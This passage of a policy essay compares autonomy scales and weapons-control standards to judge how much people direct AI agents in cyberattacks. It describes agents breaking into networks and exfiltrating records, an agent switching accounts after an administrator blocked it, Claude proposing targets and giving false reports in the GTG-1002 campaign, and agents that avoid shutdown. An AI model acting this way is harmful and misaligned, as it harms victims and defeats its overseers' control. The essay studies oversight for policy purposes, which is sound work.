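Leaving the destination out of the driving task does little harm on the road, because a trip to the airport is not usually more dangerous to others than a trip to the station. In a cyberattack, however, choosing the destination means choosing the victim. SAE acknowledges that driverless fleets may automate timing, routes and even the choice of destination, within purposes that people set. Automating these choices does not raise the level, because SAE still leaves them outside the driving task.

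The man in the dental chain example let the agent pick the victim. If another man had named the chain himself but otherwise used the same agent in the same way, a scale copied from J3016 would put both operations at the same level. People chose GTG-1002's targets, but that would not affect its level either.

Such a scale also has no level for approval points, where an agent could continue but needs a person's permission. At Level 2, the car keeps going unless the driver corrects it, and at Level 3, the person takes over because the system cannot continue. The remote assistant who identifies the empty bag comes closest to the person giving permission, but she is helping a vehicle that is stuck, and her involvement doesn't change its level.

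The man in the dental chain example did not supervise the agent and was not expected to take over if it failed, so in J3016's terms he was closer to a passenger than a driver. Removing his one approval point would not change that classification, even though it gave him his only chance to stop the patients' records from leaving.

Fallback is hard to translate because an attacker has no duty to stop safely. When the administrator closed the remote-access account, the agent continued through another one without help, which could count as automated fallback. But a Level 4 car's fallback ends in a stable stop that lowers the risk to other people, while the agent's response prolonged the risk. Even an agent that stopped at once might leave behind a hidden account or a half-encrypted database.

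A self-spreading worm that nobody can contact after release fits none of the levels well. If it uses an AI model to choose its next steps, it performs the whole task without supervision, which rules out Levels 0 to 2. It also doesn't meet the requirement of Level 3 for a person ready to take over, or that of Levels 4 and 5 for the system to reach a safe stop. The scale would therefore fail to identify attacks that nobody can call back, as would a percentage-of-actions count.

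It is also unclear who would assign the level. A carmaker knows what it designed and is expected to explain the feature's limits in the owner's manual. An attack may combine one company's model, another person's scaffold and the operator's own instructions, and none of them has to declare how the parts should work together. Investigators would have to infer the design from what the agent did, but SAE notes that even for cars, the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". Recovering the scaffold would help, because its code could show where the agent had to stop and ask a person, but it would not show how carefully anyone answered.

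### Mayoral-Vilches's six levels

A scale written for cybersecurity might avoid some of these problems. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist at Alias Robotics, proposed one with six levels, adapted from J3016 and his own earlier work. His main complaint is that vendors describe automated tools as autonomous. He calls a tool automated if it carries out predefined tasks, and autonomous if it adapts to situations its designers did not program. He worries that customers who confuse the two will reduce human oversight when they most need it.

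His table lists four capabilities. Planning means working out a strategy for testing or securing systems, scanning means detecting weaknesses, exploiting means using them, and mitigating means applying countermeasures.

| Level | What the AI does by itself | What remains with people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No tools | Nothing | Everything, without any software | Impossible in practice |
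| 1: Manual | Nothing | Every decision, with the help of tools | Metasploit |
| 2: LLM-assisted | Plan | Supervising and carrying out all actions | PentestGPT |
| 3: Semi-automated | Plan, scan, exploit | Unusual cases, validation and mitigation | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4: Cybersecurity AIs | Plan, scan, exploit, mitigate | Oversight and strategic judgement | CAI |
| 5: Autonomous | Plan, scan, exploit, mitigate | Nothing | None |

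Mayoral-Vilches's example for Level 4 is CAI, which his own company, Alias Robotics, develops. He rates it fairly cautiously, writing that CAI aims for Level 4 and calling it "semi-autonomous" in practice.

Levels 1 to 4 in the table differ mostly in what the tool can do. Levels 4 and 5 list identical capabilities and differ only in how they describe people's involvement. A threshold for "fully autonomous" attacks would probably go between those two levels, which is where the scale switches from measuring the tool to measuring the operator's role.

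Mitigation also suits defenders better than attackers. A thief has little use for an agent that repairs the weaknesses it finds. If his agent can plan, scan and exploit but not mitigate, the table puts it at Level 3, whether he watches every step or none. Adding a repair function would raise the agent to Level 4 without changing his involvement. Yet the table has no separate columns for choosing a victim or taking data.

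*CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a later guide to CAI, matches the levels to three ways of working with AI. The AI is a tool at Levels 0 to 2, a partner at Levels 2 to 4 and an agent at Levels 4 to 5. Level 4 therefore covers both a partner, where a person makes the final decision, and an agent, where there is "human oversight only". An investigator who knew only that a system was Level 4 could not tell which arrangement applied. The guide is good evidence that the levels do not determine the operator's role, since Mayoral-Vilches helped to write it.

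### XBOW and the human veto

Mayoral-Vilches's main example of exaggerated autonomy is XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing. In 2025 it reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies, often for a reward. XBOW had produced 1,060 findings, and its makers called it "fully autonomous" and wrote that it "requires no human input". They also acknowledged that their security team reviewed its reports before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

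XBOW also checked its findings automatically. If it flagged a web page that might run an attacker's code, for example, a separate program opened the page in a browser to see whether the code ran. In some cases a second AI model reviewed the first model's result. Mayoral-Vilches treats these checks as further automation because they follow scripts and cannot judge unfamiliar cases. He counts the security team's review as human involvement and places XBOW at Levels 3 to 4.

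He argues that a person who can reject a result is part of the system that decides it, so any veto point rules out Level 5, even if the person reviews the work later. He places an agent that cannot continue without a person's click at Level 3 at most, because it cannot complete its cycle of acting and adjusting alone.

He is right that XBOW's makers overstated its independence. If reviewers could keep a false report from reaching a company, the process as a whole had human input. But they reviewed each flaw only after XBOW had found it and, at least in some cases, tested it. If a test had crashed a company's server, a reviewer could have withheld the report but not prevented the crash. A single level for XBOW doesn't show that people had more control over the reports than over the tests.

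HackerOne's rules also required the review. If HackerOne dropped the requirement and XBOW's makers stopped reviewing reports, the veto would disappear, along with one of Mayoral-Vilches's reasons for denying XBOW Level 5, even though the software would be the same. Because this part of his scale depends on the operator's role and the table of capabilities depends on the tool, the two can place the same system at different levels.

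The veto rule does not come from J3016. Passengers in some driverless cars can pull an emergency lever, and the user of a Level 5 car may ask the system to disengage. A remote assistant can tell a Level 4 vehicle whether to drive on. SAE does not lower the level for any of these powers, because the system can still do all the driving and stop safely without a person.

The veto rule would be difficult to use as a legal threshold. Almost every operator can stop an agent somehow, if only by cutting off its access to the model. If that power counts as a veto, few attacks will reach Level 5, and a duty that begins there will rarely apply. If a veto counts only when someone seriously considered using it, investigators will need evidence of what the operator was doing at the time. The rule is more useful for judging advertising. A vendor that employs reviewers should not tell customers that its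 product works without people.

### The case for a few classes

A few classes could still be more practical than a percentage. If a duty began at an 80 percent AI share, a company at 81 percent could argue over whether a failed scan counts as an action. With classes, the dispute would be over whether the product requires somebody to watch it, which a regulator can often settle by reading the instructions and trying the product. The regulator could then attach a different duty to each class.

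China's new rules are the best example of this approach. City News Service reports that mandatory standards will take effect in January 2027 for Level 2 driving assistance and in July for Levels 3 and 4. Carmakers will bear some legal responsibility for accidents at Levels 3 and 4. They will also find it harder to advertise a car as "L2.9", which suggests that the car nearly drives itself even though the driver is still held responsible. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association expects vehicle data to show within seconds of a crash whether a person or the system was driving.

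A similar scheme could work for companies that sell agents for authorised security testing. A regulator could require the vendor to declare who must watch the agent, who takes over when it fails, which systems it may enter and how it stops. The regulator could also require the vendor to keep logs, and compare them with the declaration. A criminal who builds his own scaffold would make no declaration, so investigators would have to infer the design from the evidence he left behind.

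Duties that begin at a particular level also give companies a reason to stay just below it. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes European carmakers retreating from Level 3, where the manufacturer becomes liable, to "Level 2+", which is not one of SAE's six levels. Level 2+ cars can offer hands-free motorway driving, but the driver remains responsible. BMW is dropping its Level 3 feature from the updated 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same with its S-Class.

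Liability only partly explains carmakers' retreat from Level 3. The systems also cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The vendor of a hacking agent could move down a class much more easily than a carmaker. It might need only to add an approval screen and a line in the terms of service requiring customers to supervise the agent at all times.

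## What the human-control standards for weapons would require

Vendors can add an approval screen at little cost, but it gives people control only if the person using it knows enough to refuse an action and can still prevent it. Governments have discussed a similar problem for more than ten years in talks about weapons that choose their own targets. Many want to require meaningful human control, though they disagree about what it takes. The term means that people know enough about a weapon's use, and have enough influence over it, to be accountable for it.

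No weapons standard binds the man who rented an agent to rob a dental chain, but the standards are a useful comparison because they start from the choice of target. The levels of driving automation leave that choice out, and a percentage-of-actions count includes it as only one action among thousands.

### The American directive

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, reproduces the 2023 text with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not state which level is appropriate, so a commander's judgment in launching a weapon might be enough, even if the weapon selects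 its target an hour later.

The definitions are more exact. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but it may find and rank possible targets for the operator and decide when to fire.

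The 2023 edition explains what counts as a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. The directive also defines an operator as a person, and Sari (2026) concludes that a human must make the assessment reserved to the operator, so a supervising AI's approval of a target would not count.

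At the UN talks, the United States (2020) illustrated the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons with a missile that can recognise and attack tanks by itself. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find tanks. In a separate submission, the United States argued against defining these weapons by "levels" of autonomy or by how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, because advances in technology could make such criteria obsolete.

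Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a human selects, need no such review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The Pentagon therefore already uses human selection of targets as a threshold for requiring review. But it applies the threshold to its own weapons, before use, with full access to the design. A company reporting a break-in would have to work out afterwards how an unknown attacker's agent had chosen its targets.

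The directive also requires a weapon, once launched, to finish its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. Getting that input is an approval point, which the driving levels do not include.

None of these requirements cover hacking tools, because the directive excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Without that exclusion, the directive would arguably cover them, since it otherwise extends to "non-kinetic" force, which works without physical impact. The exclusion removes cyber tools from this policy's reviews but does not exempt them from the law of war. The software in an ordinary missile must still pass tests of its resistance to hacking.

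The 2023 wording may not last. In *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, Edwards (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its policies. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, these updates included revising the policy on autonomy in weapons within 90 days. The deadline was in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text will need to check whether the Pentagon has replaced it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

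### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition but draws stricter rules from it. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects 12 definitions from governments and international bodies. The ICRC's, from 2016, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking means using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

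Some other definitions are much narrower. China's 2018 definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, while the American one includes weapons that an operator can override. The man in the dental chain example could have shut down his agent at any time, so China's definition would exclude the agent, however little attention he paid to it. Taddeo and Blanchard warn that a ban based on a narrow definition may not apply to any weapon that anyone is building.

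The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a treaty that would ban weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and become civilian again hours later, and a weapon already launched might not detect the change. The ICRC therefore relies on restricting targets as well as improving supervision.

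The working paper was addressed to a group of governmental experts (GGE) that met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures for achieving it. Most have a fairly clear counterpart in a cyber operation:

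| Measure in the draft | Possible counterpart in a cyber operation |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | A named person who has checked that the operation is lawful |
| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits on which organisations and systems the agent may enter, how many and for how long |
| No significant change to the mission without human intervention | The agent must ask before it pursues a new kind of system |
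| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction | A working command channel, or code that expires |

NotPetya would have failed the second row because its creators could not confine it to Ukraine. The breach of Monterrey's water utility tests the third row. Claude identified a server linked to industrial equipment and proposed it as a target, which arguably changed the mission. A person intervened only if the attacker agreed to the attempt before Claude made it.

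The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Beforehand, the chair put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Whether a system falls under the description depends on what it is capable of doing, not on what its makers designed it for. A group of targets is specific only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves. If they set a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls under the description.

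States agreed on the words but still disagreed about their effect. At the same session, Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia insisted that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

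The review conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to produce an instrument within two years. The parties agreed to "develop" the instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weakened outcome to Russian opposition. Experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations a month earlier.

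Rain Liivoja, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, thinks there will probably be no treaty by the end of 2028, according to The Standard's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*. A legislator borrowing an international test of human control for cyber operations would therefore have to choose between drafts and national policies.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account of meaningful human control. It has two conditions, and neither requires a person to approve each action.

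The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to disconnect infected computers in order to protect its patients. One infected computer runs the screen nurses use to watch heart rhythms. If the agent disconnects that computer, it follows its instruction but defeats the reason for the instruction, so it fails the tracking condition. If it disconnects the other infected computers and alerts a nurse before touching this one, it meets the condition, even though nobody approved any of the disconnections.

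The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do in the world. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. In the hospital, tracing could fail if the supplier had no way of knowing that the network contained medical equipment and the staff had no way of knowing that the agent could disconnect that equipment. No one person would then have all of the necessary understanding.

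Most practical tests instead check whether, at a particular moment, a person approved the action, what she knew, how long she had and whether she could have stopped it. These facts are easier to establish from a log, but they can lead to the opposite result. A nurse who clicked "allow" on a list of 40 machine names would have approved disconnecting the heart monitor, even though the system had failed to track the reason for protecting the network.

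Whether an attack meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. If the operator's reasons count, an agent that steals exactly what the operator wanted is under excellent control, even if the operator left the agent unattended. If moral reasons count, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended, they include the patients' interest in keeping their records private, so every theft fails the condition regardless of how much the operator did. Tracking doesn't measure the operator's involvement on either reading. It is much more useful for hospitals and security testers, who have legitimate reasons that an agent can follow or defeat.

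Tracing is more informative about attackers because it separates those who understood what they were releasing from those who did not. The student who released the Morris worm in 1988 evidently had not foreseen its effects, since he tried to warn people once he saw them. But he may have been able to foresee them, for example by testing the worm on a few machines first. The condition also covers people who were in a position to understand, so it does not reward an operator for not finding out.

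### Selecting and engaging on a network

An autonomous weapon can select a target without a person, unlike a tool that advises people or a missile that flies to a target they have chosen. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* makes this point and notes that the meaning of "selection" has received strikingly little attention. This gap matters even more on a network, because an intruder narrows down the target repeatedly, from a company to a server to a flaw in one program, and any of these choices could count as selecting.

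Naming a company is closest to the ordinary meaning, because it largely settles who will be harmed. It also fits the American idea of a specific target group fairly well, since a company's systems form a bounded set that the agent did not define. The fit is weaker in that an attacker who names a company may not know what machines it has, or that one of them also holds another firm's files, whereas a commander who identifies a tank formation has usually seen it or had a report on it.

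If each server counts as a target, almost every agent selects its own targets. GTG-1002's operators named organisations, but Claude worked out which databases inside them were worth opening. Under this reading, choosing the server in Monterrey would count as selecting a target, but so would choosing a print server. A threshold based on it would therefore catch most intrusions by agents and distinguish poorly between them.

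Running an exploit resembles engaging a target more than selecting one, but breaking into a server may do little or no damage. By the ICRC's 2016 definition, an attack uses force or neutralises, damages or destroys something. Encrypting a hospital's files would probably neutralise them, but copying patients' records does none of these things. An espionage campaign might therefore include no engagement, and an agent that never engages a target cannot be an autonomous weapon, even if no person is involved at any stage.

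The UN drafts do not settle this. The December 2025 text included systems that only damage objects. A later draft added the words "with lethal force", which would make it harder still to include data theft. Israel welcomed the addition in a session transcribed by the United Nations. A law on cyber operations would need its own definition of engagement, such as the first action that enters, alters, copies from or disables a system without its owner's permission. That definition would cover the break-in, and anything later would come after the threshold.

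### A named victim and a class of victims

The dental chain example shows how much depends on these definitions. The first man let the agent pick a chain in his region, while the second named the chain himself. Both men approved only the removal of the records, after reading a three-line summary. The table applies the American definitions as if they covered cyber operations.

| Target | Engagement | First man (set a class) | Second man (named the chain) |
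|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Break-in | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Each server | Break-in | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| The company | Removal of records | Semi-autonomous, if the summary named the chain | Semi-autonomous |
| Each server | Removal of records | Semi-autonomous, if the summary named the server | Semi-autonomous, if the summary named the server |

Surprisingly, the first man's single click could make the whole operation semi-autonomous if the engagement is the removal of the records. The agent proposed a target and he accepted it before the agent engaged, which the directive allows for a semi-autonomous weapon. But by then the agent had spent hours inside the victim's network without his knowing whose it was. If the engagement is the break-in, his click came too late to count. The first row gives the most sensible answer for this pair because it separates the man who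 chose the victim from the man who did not.

The UN chair's emphasis on capability could lead to a different result. Both men rented an agent that was capable of choosing a victim, so on that basis alone both used an autonomous system, although his remarks on specific groups of targets suggest that the second man's operation might fall outside the description. Capability is a reasonable starting point for a treaty on which weapons states may build, but it is a poor way to describe a particular intrusion, because an investigator cannot learn from it what the operator left to the agent.

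Setting a class also makes mistakes harder to identify. Suppose the agent breaks into a different dental chain. The second man can recognise the error and stop the agent, and an investigator who finds his instructions can recognise it too. For the first man it is not an error, because any chain would have satisfied him.

The distinction between the two men is less clear than the table implies. If there is only one dental chain in the region, the first man has in effect named it. If there are three, he has still narrowed the choice far more than someone who asks for "any company with weak passwords". The second man may have copied the name from a list that a model wrote for him. Investigators would learn more by asking how many organisations met the operator's description and where the description came from than by asking only whether he typed a name.

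GTG-1002 shows how far the ordinary use of "autonomous" departs from the weapons definitions. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the US Army's cyber institute, calls the campaign "the first documented autonomous cyber attack". But people chose the organisations to attack and approved the exploitation. If an organisation counts as a target group, the directive of the researchers' own department would class the campaign as semi-autonomous, except for any system that Claude entered without approval.

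### Approval without judgement

Reporting on the war in Gaza casts doubt on an assumption shared by all of these definitions, that an operator who selects a target has made a judgement about it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10 percent.

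The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and military orders.

The two accounts differ over what happened before the 20 seconds. If analysts had already established who a person was from other evidence, a short final check could be adequate. If the system's output was the main evidence, 20 seconds was not enough to discover that it was wrong. The length of the final check doesn't show which account is right, so an investigator would need the records of the earlier checks.

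A reviewer's refusals may be better evidence of human control than the time he spends. If a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its errors are independent, the chance that 50 targets in a row are all correct is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. A reviewer who approves 50 in a row has therefore almost certainly let an error through. This shows that his approval added little protection, but not that he was careless, since some errors may be impossible to detect from the information he has.

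The weapons standards deal with this problem mainly through preparation. The UN draft asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Both the draft and the American directive call for training and for interfaces that operators can understand. Neither sets a minimum review time or a minimum amount of evidence. The omission is understandable, since no single figure would suit targets as different as an incoming rocket and a house, but it means that a cursory review could count as "human judgement".

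A military reviewer is supposed to protect people who should not be targets, so hasty approval removes a safeguard for them. In a criminal intrusion, the reviewer checks the agent's findings to help the attack succeed. GTG-1002's operators had good reason to check Claude's reports, which were sometimes false, but more careful checking would have made the attack more effective without making the victims any safer. Tests of knowledge and time are therefore most useful where somebody has a duty to use the information well, as a security tester or the supplier of a defensive agent does.

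### Control set in advance

A defender may have less than 20 seconds to act. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe an electricity grid that has to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures. No person could approve that in time. They argue that people have to exercise control through the system's design, by deciding beforehand which actions it may take, when it must call someone and what it must record. Responsibility then depends more on those choices and a later audit than on a decision during the attack.

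The Pentagon has made a similar argument from speed about weapons. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

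The objection to control by design is that nobody judges the actual case. Suppose engineers allow a defensive agent to cut off any part of the network that shows signs of attack, after checking that each part can safely be offline for an hour. Six months later, a clinic moves its dialysis machines to a building that depends on one of those parts. The agent later cuts off that part, as its limits allow, and the machines stop. Everyone involved made a reasonable decision about the network as it used to be, but no one considered the patients now in the building. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept part of this, writing that after such an incident "no human may have acted at that moment".

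Their design limits only partly answer the objection. They note that grid operators generally confine automatic responses to the network and forbid software to change safety-critical equipment without a person's authorisation. This reserves human judgement for the actions likely to do the most damage, but it would not have helped the clinic, because cutting off a network looked like the safe option. The operators could reduce that risk by reviewing the limits whenever the network changes, and by having the agent alert a person as soon as it acts, so that someone can reverse a disconnection within minutes. Alerting a person after the agent acts would not help with actions that can't be reversed, such as launching a missile or copying records.

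Speed is therefore a good reason to act without approval when delay would cause harm and someone can soon undo the action. Defenders can often meet both conditions, but attackers rarely meet either. For example, a thief does not need to copy a database within milliseconds, and the owner cannot make the data secret again after it is copied.

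## Scales for cyber operations and a record of who makes each decision

Security companies and AI developers have scales for rating attacks by AI agents. Most of these scales combine the agent's autonomy and the attack's difficulty into one rating. An operation can therefore get a higher rating because its operator left more decisions to the agent, or only because the agent has become better at hacking. A decision record, which lists who made each of an operation's main decisions, distinguishes between these two cases.

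### Google's stages

In its report of 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group sorted attackers' use of AI into numbered stages. According to Mancini (2026), in *Google*, the group's analysts put the current threat at Stage 5. The three most advanced uses are:

| Stage | What the AI carries out | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Several phases of an attack | At least one operator |
| 6 | Simple attacks | Minimal |
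| 7 | Sophisticated attacks | None |

Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, Infosecurity Magazine reports, which would mean between February and May 2027.

Stage 5 requires an operator but does not specify what the operator decides. It would include both GTG-1002's operators, who named every victim and approved each break-in, and the man in the dental chain example, who left those decisions to his agent.

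From Stage 6 to Stage 7, attacks become more sophisticated and people less involved. A sophisticated attack with one human approval falls between the two stages. A simple attack that nobody supervises, such as a worm that spreads through well-known flaws, has more autonomy than Stage 6 requires but lacks the sophistication for Stage 7. The stages work well enough as a forecast if sophistication and autonomy grow together, as Google seems to expect, but less well for comparing two attacks in the same month.

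### What exploit_agent did alone

The most discussed finding in Google's report is exploit_agent, a framework that Google's analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The framework connects several AI models and watches for security updates to popular web applications. It compares the code before and after each update to work out which flaw the developer fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying that attackers had automated this work "without a human in the loop for the first time".

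Google had already used similar words about a less advanced case in its previous quarterly report, published in September and covered in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. An attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details in less than six hours. The agent managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and changed its internet addresses "without manual intervention". But in the same report, Google wrote that it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines on real targets.

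So the change by November was in which phases ran without a person. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee listed these phases as discovering the vulnerability, writing the exploit code and using it to gain unauthorised access.

People evidently did some of the other work, such as setting up the server and paying for or stealing access to the models. A comment in the configuration file, in Russian, describes the access keys as intended for a "pilot" of automatic exploitation. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports another comment, which tells whoever is setting up the framework to enter the keys "here, not in the chat". A model may have written that comment, since it sounds like a chatbot's advice to a user, but the advice would make little sense unless a person was going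 to enter the keys.

It is harder to establish what happened after a break-in. The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and planting programs that give an attacker remote control. Google has not said whether a person or the framework ran those scripts. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google also has not shown that an exploit written by the framework led to the data theft. The operator could have obtained the data by hand and kept it on the same server.

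Some accounts of the finding left out these limits. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a short post announcing the report, applies the phrase "all without human involvement" only to scanning updates, identifying the flaw and building an attack. The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* extends the claim to an entire attack, and Kumari's headline does much the same. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* keeps the limit, saying there was no human involvement "in those stages". Google's rating supports the narrower reading, because an attack at Stage 5 still has a human operator.

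### Autonomy and skill on the same scale

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has a more demanding category, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. Such an agent could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks as capably as a sophisticated criminal group, or possibly an intelligence agency, and could do so for weeks or months "without continuous human oversight". It would also need to keep itself running, for example by obtaining computing power and avoiding shutdown.

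Only one part of this definition concerns people, and it is fairly weak. An agent meets it even if its operator reads a summary every evening and can call the agent off, because that is not continuous oversight. The rest of the definition concerns the agent's skill and endurance. An agent that broke into badly protected websites for a year with nobody watching would not qualify, because its targets were too easy. An agent that could spend months inside a defence ministry's network would qualify even if its operator chose to approve every step, because the definition depends on what the agent can do.

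The Institute acknowledges that people may still direct such agents. It expects some operators to set up an agent's servers or restore them after a shutdown, and others to avoid doing so because each contact helps investigators identify them. It treats an agent that escapes its operator's control as a separate and more speculative danger. Calling an agent highly autonomous therefore doesn't establish whether a person was directing its attack.

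The Institute suggested 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when these agents become feasible, based on a simple extrapolation of earlier progress. Google expects "fully autonomous" and "sophisticated" attacks by May 2027. The two forecasts may be closer than they seem, because an attack could be sophisticated by Google's standard without lasting months or needing an agent that can rebuild its own infrastructure.

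AI developers also refer to human involvement in the thresholds that determine which safeguards a model needs. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems "without human intervention". A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal.

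In these thresholds, "without human intervention" describes a test in which the evaluator gives the model a task and no further help. Suppose one agent breaks into a bank's well-protected network after a single hint from an expert, and another breaks into a small shop's website with no help. The second needed less human involvement, but most people would worry more about the first. Neither result would meet OpenAI's threshold, which requires both skill and independence.

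This is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, because there is no operator yet whose involvement it could measure. But crossing the threshold is poor evidence of how much humans were involved in any later attack, because a criminal may give detailed orders to a model that could have acted alone.

Google DeepMind separated two kinds of danger more clearly in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). One threshold covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, and another covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack. The amateur could be involved throughout the second kind of attack.

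An operator's skill also affects how much control they have. According to ETV Bharat, the FBI has warned that ARTEX, the open-source agent framework in its November alert, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. A novice may be asked to approve a step they don't understand, while an expert using the same framework could spot a bad plan and refuse it. A scale that rates only the software would put both operations at the same level.

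Wettstein's MIT master's thesis, *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2025), gives more direct evidence that people's role is separate from the agent's ability. Wettstein built three interfaces for the same autonomous system in a simulated network. One put the user in the loop, one on the loop and one out of the loop. The interfaces show that a designer can change the user's role without changing the underlying system. The thesis presents them as a proof of concept, so they don't show how well people would supervise a real operation.

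### Four functions and five roles

Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft and air traffic control long before AI agents. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision) and rates the automation of each separately. A weather radar, for example, automates much of the gathering but leaves the pilot to decide whether to change course.

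The scale for decisions runs from 1 to 10. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it suggests an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At level 7, it acts and then has to tell the person, and at level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

Applied to the moment of breaking in, the four functions show where GTG-1002's operation and exploit_agent differ:

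| Function | GTG-1002 | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Claude | Framework |
| Analysing it | Claude | Framework |
| Deciding to break in | Claude proposed, a person approved | Framework |
| Carrying it out | Claude | Framework |

They differ only in the decision. GTG-1002's break-ins were at about level 5 on the ten-level scale. The level for exploit_agent was at least 7, but outsiders can't be more exact without knowing what the framework reported to its operator afterwards.

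Separate ratings can still hide how one function affects another. Because Claude gathered and analysed all the information, GTG-1002's operators knew little about a target except what Claude reported, and some of that was false. Parasuraman and colleagues warned about this kind of dependence, because people can become complacent about automation that usually works and lose track of the situation when they stop making the decisions themselves. They therefore advised designers to consider the effect on people first, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

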